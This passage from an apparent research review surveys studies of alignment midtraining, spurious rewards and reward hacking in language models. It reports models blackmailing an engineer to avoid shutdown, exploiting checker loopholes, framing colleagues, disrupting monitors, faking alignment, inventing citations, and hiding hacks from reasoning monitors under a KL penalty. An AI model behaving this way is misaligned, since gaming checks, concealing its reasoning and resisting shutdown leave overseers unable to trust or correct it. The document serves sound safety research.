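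In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training is less helpful. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages. The system can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, the models could not have learned its rules in pretraining. This mattered because the study used open-weight Gemma and GLM models, whose original training data is not public.

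The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues trained one copy on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then trained on Olmo 3's instruction data and on 8,192 examples of the task. In the basic version, following the charter and maximizing profit always led to the same choice, so the examples fit either motive. In a second version, 164 of the examples (2%) clearly favoured the motive opposed to the one in the documents. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives conflict.

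| Midtraining documents | Task examples | Choices that match the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

Midtraining can therefore decide how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but a few clear ones can override it. Only 2% of the examples indicated which motive was correct, and all of those contradicted the documents, so it is not surprising that the model learned from them. Still, a real post-training dataset can have millions of examples, and a few hundred of them could easily reward the wrong motive. Using up to a billion tokens of midtraining had less effect than changing the mix of task examples.

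A developer might not notice the change by talking to the model. The charter model that had seen the 164 profit examples could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. But it had become more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as following it became more expensive.

Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the task examples all followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five clauses with or without the charter documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in the 27B Gemma 3 model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. This is a serious weakness if midtraining is meant to cover situations that developers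 can't demonstrate.

A second setting gave a worse result. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". After midtraining, they fine-tuned the models on code that used four of the language's new rules. The models got better at those four but worse at four others that appeared only in the midtraining documents.

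The effect of the charter documents also depended on the post-training method. In a 26B Gemma 4 model, the documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. One possible reason is that comparing prices is easier than applying several clauses, so reinforcement learning favours it when both earn the same reward.

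Most of these results come from a single seed and one rather artificial task, and companies may have better midtraining methods. The basic finding appeared in all three main models, though, which ranged from 12B to about 110B parameters. A 4B Gemma model showed no effect at any amount of midtraining up to 50 million tokens.

### Comparison with Claude

The most favourable evidence from production models comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the engineer responsible. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems that behave well. After brief training on ordinary chats, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared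 with 65% without the documents and stories. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect also lasted through reinforcement learning when they compared versions of a model in Claude's small Haiku class, with and without the constitution documents. The seeming conflict with OpenAI's result might come from differences in the reinforcement learning or in the documents the two companies used. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's trained only mathematics, code and reasoning. A researcher could separate these explanations by applying each kind of reinforcement learning to copies of the same midtrained Olmo 3 model, then repeating the comparison with the other company's type of document.

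The studies also seem to disagree about whether knowing the rules leads a model to follow them, possibly because they varied different things. Kutasov and colleagues varied the documents, kept later training much the same, and found that models that remembered the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test. Baines and colleagues varied the later training, and their models stopped following the charter even though they still remembered it. Knowledge of the rules may predict behaviour only when later training doesn't reward breaking them.

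Kutasov and colleagues also compared different kinds of chat training. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant faced dilemmas like those in the test and behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Conversations in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. A set of 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas themselves, worked as well on the test as the larger set and gave better results on a broader automated audit.

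Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these particular tests. The company also made many other changes to its safety training over the same period, so Opus 4.5's score can't show how much the documents contributed. The controlled experiments are better evidence of their effect, but they used only small and mid-sized Claude models, and outsiders can't repeat them.

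Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, later reported notable cases of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. These cases don't show whether the documents and stories helped, because nobody has compared these models with versions trained without them. The cases are consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' warning that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on situations like the test could improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

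## Reward hacking and wrong rewards in small models

In RLVR, a model learns from its own answers instead of from text that somebody chose, as in pretraining and SFT, so a scoring mistake can teach it something that none of its training text demonstrates. Researchers can study this in small open models by training many copies with a reward they know is wrong.

### How a flawed check gets learned

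Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR. Like Olmo 3's version, it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, and an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely. The usual GRPO formula, as Chen, Li and colleagues give it in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

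*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Suppose a check runs each program in a group of four on a few fixed test cases, and one program just prints stored outputs for those cases.

| Answer | Easier problem: reward | Advantage | Harder problem: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt 1 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Honest attempt 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Honest attempt 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
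| Stored outputs | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |

On the easier problem, training reinforces the trick and the real solution equally. On the harder problem, it reinforces only the trick, and more strongly, because a lone success has a reward further above its group's average. A flawed check is therefore most dangerous on problems that the model can't yet solve without the trick.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whichever part earned the reward, so training reinforces incidental habits along with whatever passed the check. To keep any one update from changing the model too much, GRPO uses clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction, typically 20%.

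### Optimizing a learned reward for too long

Before RLVR, developers mostly optimized models against a learned reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of too much of this optimization. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against each proxy. The language model's gold score rose at first and later fell, even as its proxy score kept improving.

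They optimized in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps whichever of *n* answers the proxy scores highest. The gold score followed a different formula for each:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25 (invented values), the best-of-*n* score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and the whole gain is gone by *d* = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

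Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. The size of the model being optimized mattered much less. A 1.2B model and a 6B model reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points, though the 6B model improved less.

Later work supports the general pattern better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a 70B gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). At all three sizes, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Each tenfold increase in data helps a little less than the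 one before. But their experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test the reinforcement learning formula.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, as well as rise and then fall. The shape of the curve depends on which answers the proxy overrates. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't reliably predict how well it will work when a model trains against it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tasks but often lose that lead during such training.

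None of these studies fits Gao and colleagues' formula to reinforcement learning on a current reasoning model. Evidence on the effect of model size is also limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed reported trends for several risks and found that most comparisons cover two to five sizes within one family. Larger reward models help against reward hacking, but more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward more.

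### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the check in RLVR with progressively worse ones. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
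| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

If rewarding answers at random raises a model's score nearly as much as rewarding correct answers, a higher score is weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything. But this result mostly did not hold across model families. The table covers six of the ten models that Shao and colleagues trained, and its two Python columns describe the models before RLVR.

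| Model | MATH-500 score before RLVR | Answers containing Python | Change in score when made to start with Python | Effect of spurious rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65% | +15.0 | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 54% | +24.2 | Gains, but slow with random rewards |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92% | −19.4 | Clear gains, except from random rewards |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | −21.6 | Little gain, or a loss |
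| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | 0% | −1.2 | Roughly flat |
| OLMo 2 7B after SFT | 21.4% | 98% | −2.8 | Flat or worse |

Smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that these rewards can bring out.

The gains may also be smaller than they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one. Graphcore Research's summary of the study, *Spurious Rewards*, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%, which would reduce the gain from random rewards to about 6 points. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, adding meaningless filler text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, according to their slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025). A different prompt might therefore have produced much of the same improvement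 as random rewards.

### Why random rewards might help

Shao and colleagues think RLVR strengthens useful habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python while working out a problem, even though it can't run the code. It got 61% of problems right when it did this and 28% when it didn't. With random rewards, the share of answers containing Python rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from ordinary language to code.

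They also tested this explanation directly. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others. Rewarding boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B once answers with Python no longer earned the reward. Rewarding wrong answers still helped under the same restriction, so Python can't be the only useful habit. OLMo 2 7B after SFT used Python in almost every answer and did worse with it. For this model, the restriction turned losses into gains of 5.5 to 8.9 points. These experiments are good evidence that a model's existing habits affect how it responds to a bad reward.

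Random rewards can strengthen one habit over another, even though positive and negative advantages are equally likely and should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% relative increase. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach it, because that would take it to 102%, but a token at 2% stops at 2.4%. Common habits can therefore keep growing after rare ones have hit the limit. The February 2026 revision of their paper makes this the main explanation.

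Studies disagree about the role of clipping in training with random rewards. Without clipping, Shao and colleagues saw no consistent improvement, though individual runs rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that simpler algorithms without clipping or normalization left performance unchanged. But when Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same data, runs without clipping often improved and runs with it could get worse. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because under random rewards the ordinary part points in random directions and largely cancels out, while a small consistent bias can accumulate. The question remains open because results vary so much between runs.

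Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards work better on strong models because most of their answers are already correct, so fewer wrong answers get rewarded by chance. This explains why random rewards do less harm to a strong model, but it is less clear why they should improve it.

Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the benchmarks. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions from common mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards prompt the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. One result from Shao and colleagues fits this explanation. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, wrong and random rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 contest, held after the models' training data cutoff, weak and spurious rewards changed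 scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage.

Chen and colleagues report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama 8B model, previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the run collapsed. This shows that gains from random rewards aren't unique to Qwen, but it is weak evidence against memorization, because both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 also show signs that MATH-500 was in their training data. A better test would use problems that cannot have been in the training data.

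### Random rewards across OLMo 2 checkpoints

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from pretraining and midtraining and trained each for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, once with correct rewards and once with random ones.

Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, at 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3 points. After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, accuracy started at 13.5% and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. The timing suggests that midtraining, which used more selective and task-focused data, gave the model something that even random updates could bring out.

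The average gain at that checkpoint came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. The effect also appeared and disappeared during midtraining. Across 12 checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. If half of all runs succeed, a researcher who trains three copies has a one in eight chance of seeing no successes. Experiments with one or two seeds per model family are therefore weak evidence that random rewards work in one family and not in another.

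Because the problems were new, memorized answers can't account for these gains. Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation by giving two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early midtraining, the same answers with the same random rewards.

| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint from the end of pretraining | 0.6 | 4.5 |
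| The checkpoint from early midtraining | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Better answers helped both checkpoints, as Chen and colleagues' account predicts. But the midtraining checkpoint learned more from identical answers, so part of the difference comes from the model itself. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A later midtraining checkpoint's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. This fits the idea that training brings out a way of working the model already has, and that the instruction is enough to trigger it.

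Mao and colleagues saw a similar order of stages in Olmo 3 7B, where large gains from random rewards appeared later in midtraining. Whether random rewards work on OLMo therefore depends on the checkpoint, and the conclusion that they don't work was too broad. In SmolLM2 1.7B, correct rewards helped, but random rewards had only a weak effect at every checkpoint they tested. That model differs from the OLMo models in size and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

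A low starting score doesn't show that a small model is too weak to learn a task, and the same may be true of learning a hack. In the experiment, two OLMo 2 checkpoints each scored 3.5% before training, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

Developers who know that a check can be exploited may still want to know how long they can train a model before it routinely exploits the check. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6B and 4B parameters on programming problems with known loopholes, in 325 runs totaling about 9,000 GPU-hours. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers exploit a loophole.

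The rate of hacking before training did not reliably predict how long a model would take to reach the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and chance also affected the timing.

SimHack simulates training without updating a language model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. At each step, it draws a group of answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using rules learned from real runs, including how answers to one problem affect the others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely times for hacking to begin.

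Deng and colleagues fitted these rules to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used them to predict eight training setups for the 4B model. They also gave the simulator a sample of the 4B model's answers from before training. The simulator's prediction of the typical onset of hacking was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of the same setup. The simulator also ranked the setups by risk more accurately. They then used it to search for a better order of problems, and with the order it found, training ran about twice as long before hacking took over.

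Ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse, and so did sampling more answers per prompt. Sampling more answers may increase hacking partly because it gives training more chances to reinforce a trick. A trick that occurs in 1% of answers appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers but 47% of groups of 64.

What the simulator learned from a small model was useful for one almost seven times as large, which is a good result for the size test. Both models are Qwen3, so it is unknown whether the result carries over to other families. The simulator also needs reference runs on the same set of problems and a detector that recognizes the hack, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has noticed.

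### Fake citations

Reward hacking is easy to spot in programming tasks because researchers know where the loophole is. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for a less obvious case, fake citations. An evaluator who likes well-sourced answers but doesn't check the sources will reward invented ones. If post-training has the same weakness, it could teach models to invent citations.

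Naboulsi preregistered the predictions and tested them on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The 12 original models were the base, SFT, preference-trained and reinforcement-trained versions of Tülu 3 at 8B and 70B and of OLMo 2. Overall, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. These figures may be too high, because the automated judge looked up each source online and sometimes failed to find real ones.

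Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 points, or by 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for a longer answer instead had a smaller effect, so the models weren't inventing citations just to fill space.

Naboulsi also tested a more specific prediction, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. The test compared questions that had a real but obscure source with questions that had no correct source. A model would be unlikely to recall a source in either case, so Naboulsi reasoned that a difference between them would point to incentives more than to lack of knowledge. The predicted difference did not appear, even with the extra models. The original set of models had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect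 of the predicted size, and the larger set had 83%, so a smaller effect could still exist.

Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources were real. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This shows that an evaluator that doesn't check sources would reward the behaviour, but not that Tülu 3's or OLMo 2's training did. Post-training includes SFT, which has no reward to hack, and a model that has only learned to follow instructions will also produce more citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

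The main figures combine models of different sizes, so they can't show whether fabrication grows with size. Model family did seem to matter for base models. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the added models, fabricated more when asked for citations, but the Llama 70B base model behind Tülu 3 did not. Since the two are almost the same size, the difference probably comes from their training data or design.

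Showing that rewards cause fabrication requires changing the reward and retraining. With Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, a researcher could start from the released SFT model and train two copies, one rewarded for the number of citations and the other only for citations that exist. If the first copy invented far more sources, that would show that a careless reward can cause fabrication. To find out whether a careless reward caused it in the released models, the researcher would also have to rerun their original post-training without the preference for cited answers.

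## Whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour

A model that cheats on programming tests may have learned only tricks for passing them, or it may have also become more willing to deceive people or sabotage their work in other situations, as some models do after fine-tuning on insecure code. Anthropic and OpenAI have each contributed to a study that found wider effects of RL in their own models. Outside researchers have tried to reproduce both findings on Olmo 3. They partly reproduced one and failed to reproduce the other.

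### Anthropic's finding and its replication

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks from the company's real RL, where the checks had loopholes. The models rarely found the loopholes by themselves, so the researchers told them about these, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. In tests unrelated to programming, models that had learned to exploit the loopholes also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to be aligned.

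Outsiders couldn't tell whether this result was specific to Claude or to Anthropic's private training methods. To find out, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) rebuilt the experiment with public models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). They chose Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B because Ai2 had released checkpoints from before post-training, so they could add the documents at about the same point as Anthropic had. They also used GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI had already post-trained.

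The version with documents had three steps:

1. The model trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts describing the loopholes. Two passes through them came to roughly 150 million tokens.
2. It then trained on 100,000 examples from Olmo 3's instruction data, to learn the assistant format and how to use tools.
3. Finally, it went through RL on competition programming problems with three planted loopholes in the checker. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and laying out the reasoning correctly earned 1.

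The researchers picked very hard problems, so honest attempts rarely passed and most of the reward for passing came from exploiting the loopholes. As a no-hack control, they repeated the RL with the loopholes closed.

The other version left out the documents and instead described the loopholes in the system prompt, while telling the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway. With only the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The documents had taught the models about the loopholes. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned one of the three loopholes 25% to 30% of the time after training on the documents, compared with 0% to 7% before. But before RL, they almost never used a loophole unless the prompt encouraged it.

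Hacking was therefore easy to reproduce in Olmo, but the wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in each Olmo run that used the documents.

| Run | Published average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | Questions from the insecure-code study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first seed | 12.8 | 65.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
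| 7B, second seed | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 32B, first seed | 6.3 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 32B, second seed | 5.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

One test, on framing a colleague, accounts for most of the misalignment in three of the four runs. In the worst run, it contributes 65 of the 77 percentage points across the four tests. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests as unsuitable for open models, but their published averages still divide the sum of the four remaining rates by six, apparently counting the dropped tests as zeros. Dividing by four gives averages of 19.3%, 15.0%, 9.4% and 8.6%. The ranking stays the same, but anyone comparing these averages with another study's needs to know which divisor each used.

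The 7B models have the higher rates, but the evidence that hacking caused the misalignment is stronger for the 32B model, whose average was significantly above that of its no-hack control. The difference was less clear for the 7B model because its control also became slightly more misaligned during RL. In the runs with prompts, however, the 32B model had the highest average, at 6.4%, compared with 4.0% to 4.3% for the 7B model. These results show no consistent effect of model size.

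Training on the documents about hacking significantly raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL, though not in the two smaller models. Anthropic had found no such effect in its model. A researcher who compared the finished 32B model only with the original base model would therefore have blamed hacking for some misalignment that the documents had caused.

The most extreme individual answers came from models that, because of a configuration mistake, trained on the documents and then also received the prompt about loopholes during RL. One of the 7B runs averaged 14.8%, and reached 71% on framing a colleague. GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack in this setting but became significantly less misaligned.

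Inoculation prompting, one of Anthropic's remedies, tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. It reduced the wider misalignment in Anthropic's models, but when Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts with Olmo 7B, misalignment on the monitor and colleague tests was highest with the inoculation prompts. They call these results unclear and did only one run per prompt, so the results are a reason to repeat the experiment rather than to reject the remedy.

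### Hacking without documents or hints

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable programming environments and let the models find the loopholes themselves. Many of the exploits worked only on some problems, so the models had less to gain from memorizing one trick.

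Kimi and GPT-OSS both learned to hack, and also hacked more in unfamiliar environments, including a chess test in which a model can cheat to beat a strong opponent. But they often tried one exploit and gave up, or missed opportunities that seemed obvious to the researchers. On Anthropic's six misalignment tests, both scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted its monitor, as it had done before training. An automated audit found no significant differences between GPT-OSS before and after training.

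| Study | Models | How they learned of the loopholes | Learned to hack? | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Documents or prompts | Yes | Strong, across all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 | Documents | Yes | Uneven |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS | Documents | No | No hacking to test |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompts | Yes | Some, mostly on two tests |
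| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 | Found them during RL | Yes | Almost none |

### Hacking that the reasoning doesn't admit

Developers often monitor a reasoning model by reading its reasoning, which works only if the model mentions the hack there. Golechha and colleagues noticed that some of their models didn't. The reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and then the submitted program exploited a loophole. This was more common when training included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. In simplified form, the model is trained to maximize

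reward − *β* × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use such penalties partly to keep a model's writing readable.

The penalty acts on every token, including the reasoning. In effect, each token gets a small extra reward of

−*β* log [π(token) / π₀(token)]

which is negative if training has made the token more probable. Suppose RL has made a sentence admitting the hack 100 times as probable as it was at the start. With *β* = 0.02, the sentence costs 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points, a tiny amount next to the 4 points for passing the tests. If the model needed the sentence to work out the hack, it would keep it. But the same three loopholes worked on every problem, so the model could use them without thinking them through. The admission then earned nothing, and even a small penalty could remove it.

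This explanation comes from a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation* (2026), in which UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds of Olmo 32B. The penalty made the reasoning less faithful each time. In a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5 32B, the share of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it. The share may have been high even without the penalty because that model had trained on so many honest solutions.

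Two changes to the training support the explanation. When UK AISI applied the penalty to the submitted code but not to the reasoning, the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved. Subtracting half a point for unfaithful reasoning made the reasoning almost entirely faithful, although the models still hacked. But directly rewarding reasoning that looks faithful is risky because the model might learn to satisfy the judge in some other way.

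Models that admitted the hack had about three times the misalignment rate of those that didn't. The model trained with both the KL penalty and the reward for faithfulness showed the same pattern, so removing the penalty can't be the whole reason. Perhaps a model that repeatedly writes that it is going to cheat generalizes more from the experience. Or the tests may miss misalignment in a model that has learned to keep its motives out of its reasoning. The second possibility is more worrying, because a developer would see both honest-looking reasoning and good test scores.

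It isn't known how often this happens in production. Several open-weight developers use a KL penalty or something similar, but the companies with the strongest models generally don't say whether they do. UK AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini could almost always identify known exploits without reasoning first. That meets one of the conditions for hidden hacking, but it doesn't show that any of these models learned it.

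### Why Anthropic found more misalignment

The open models may have been less able to generalize from hacking to a broader character. Golechha and colleagues suggest that misalignment spreads when a model goes from "I am doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and many open models have only a weak sense of who they are. They also suspect that open models don't connect hacking with immorality as strongly as Claude does. But Yudelson and Ivanov produced emergent misalignment in both GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples, so a lack of ability alone can't explain why RL didn't produce it.

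The type of RL is another possible cause. In one of the two replications, Golechha and colleagues thought a greater variety of loopholes might cause more misalignment, because the model couldn't rely on memorized tricks. In the other, Yudelson and Ivanov used a greater variety but found less misalignment. They suggest that a model might develop a single identity as a cheater from learning a few tricks, but only a set of unrelated skills from learning many. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result, since Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied as theirs.

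Yudelson and Ivanov also left out the documents, which may have taught the other models to see reward hacking as a single trait associated with malice. But misalignment also appeared in the Anthropic and UK AISI runs that used prompts without documents. The prompt may have a similar effect because it names the behaviour, and in UK AISI's version it also made hacking an act of disobedience. To test disobedience separately, Yudelson and Ivanov took a model that already hacked and trained it for about 50 more steps with a prompt that emphatically forbade hacking. The model briefly hacked less, then resumed, without becoming misaligned. But the prompt was added late and used only for a short time, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the prompt were there from the start.

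Earlier safety training seems a more promising explanation. GPT-OSS and Kimi had been through their developers' full post-training before they learned to hack. The Olmo models in the table of results had received only brief instruction tuning, and Anthropic's had started from a pretrained model with even less. The models with the least prior post-training showed the most misalignment. This fits a suggestion in the replies to Yudelson and Ivanov's post that safety training might weaken the link between hacking and malice. The pattern comes from only a few models, which also differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it much better with Olmo 3 by running the same exploitable RL from its base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints.

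The tests probably account for some of the gap. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's original judges had marked confused or garbled answers from open models as misaligned. They replaced these judges with one strict judge that counts only clear ill intent, which makes the results more trustworthy but lowers the rates. For comparison, they fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, and its average misalignment rate rose by only about 4 points. If a method designed to cause misalignment has such a small effect on these tests, an average of 6% after reward hacking looks less like a failure to replicate.

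Publication bias may make the original effect look more general than it is. One reply to Yudelson and Ivanov mentions several failed, unpublished attempts to cause emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack through RL. Overall, the evidence suggests that learning to hack can make a model misbehave more widely, as it did in Olmo 32B, but that many models learn to hack without much other change.

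### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

Even a model with no general malice may behave well only when it expects to be rewarded for it. This is reward-seeking, which people often confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a simple game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points. The agent was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a language model might consider faking a test result, decide that the grader would probably notice, and do the task honestly. This model is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its behaviour looks perfectly good.

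A model may behave well because it seeks reward or because it is well-intentioned, and ordinary tests can't tell which. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers trained one copy of the model on synthetic documents that said the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only the preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them, so neither copy could just imitate an example.

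The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

gap = rate when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents need to describe both the grader and the user because, in early experiments that described only one, models often assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please the user.

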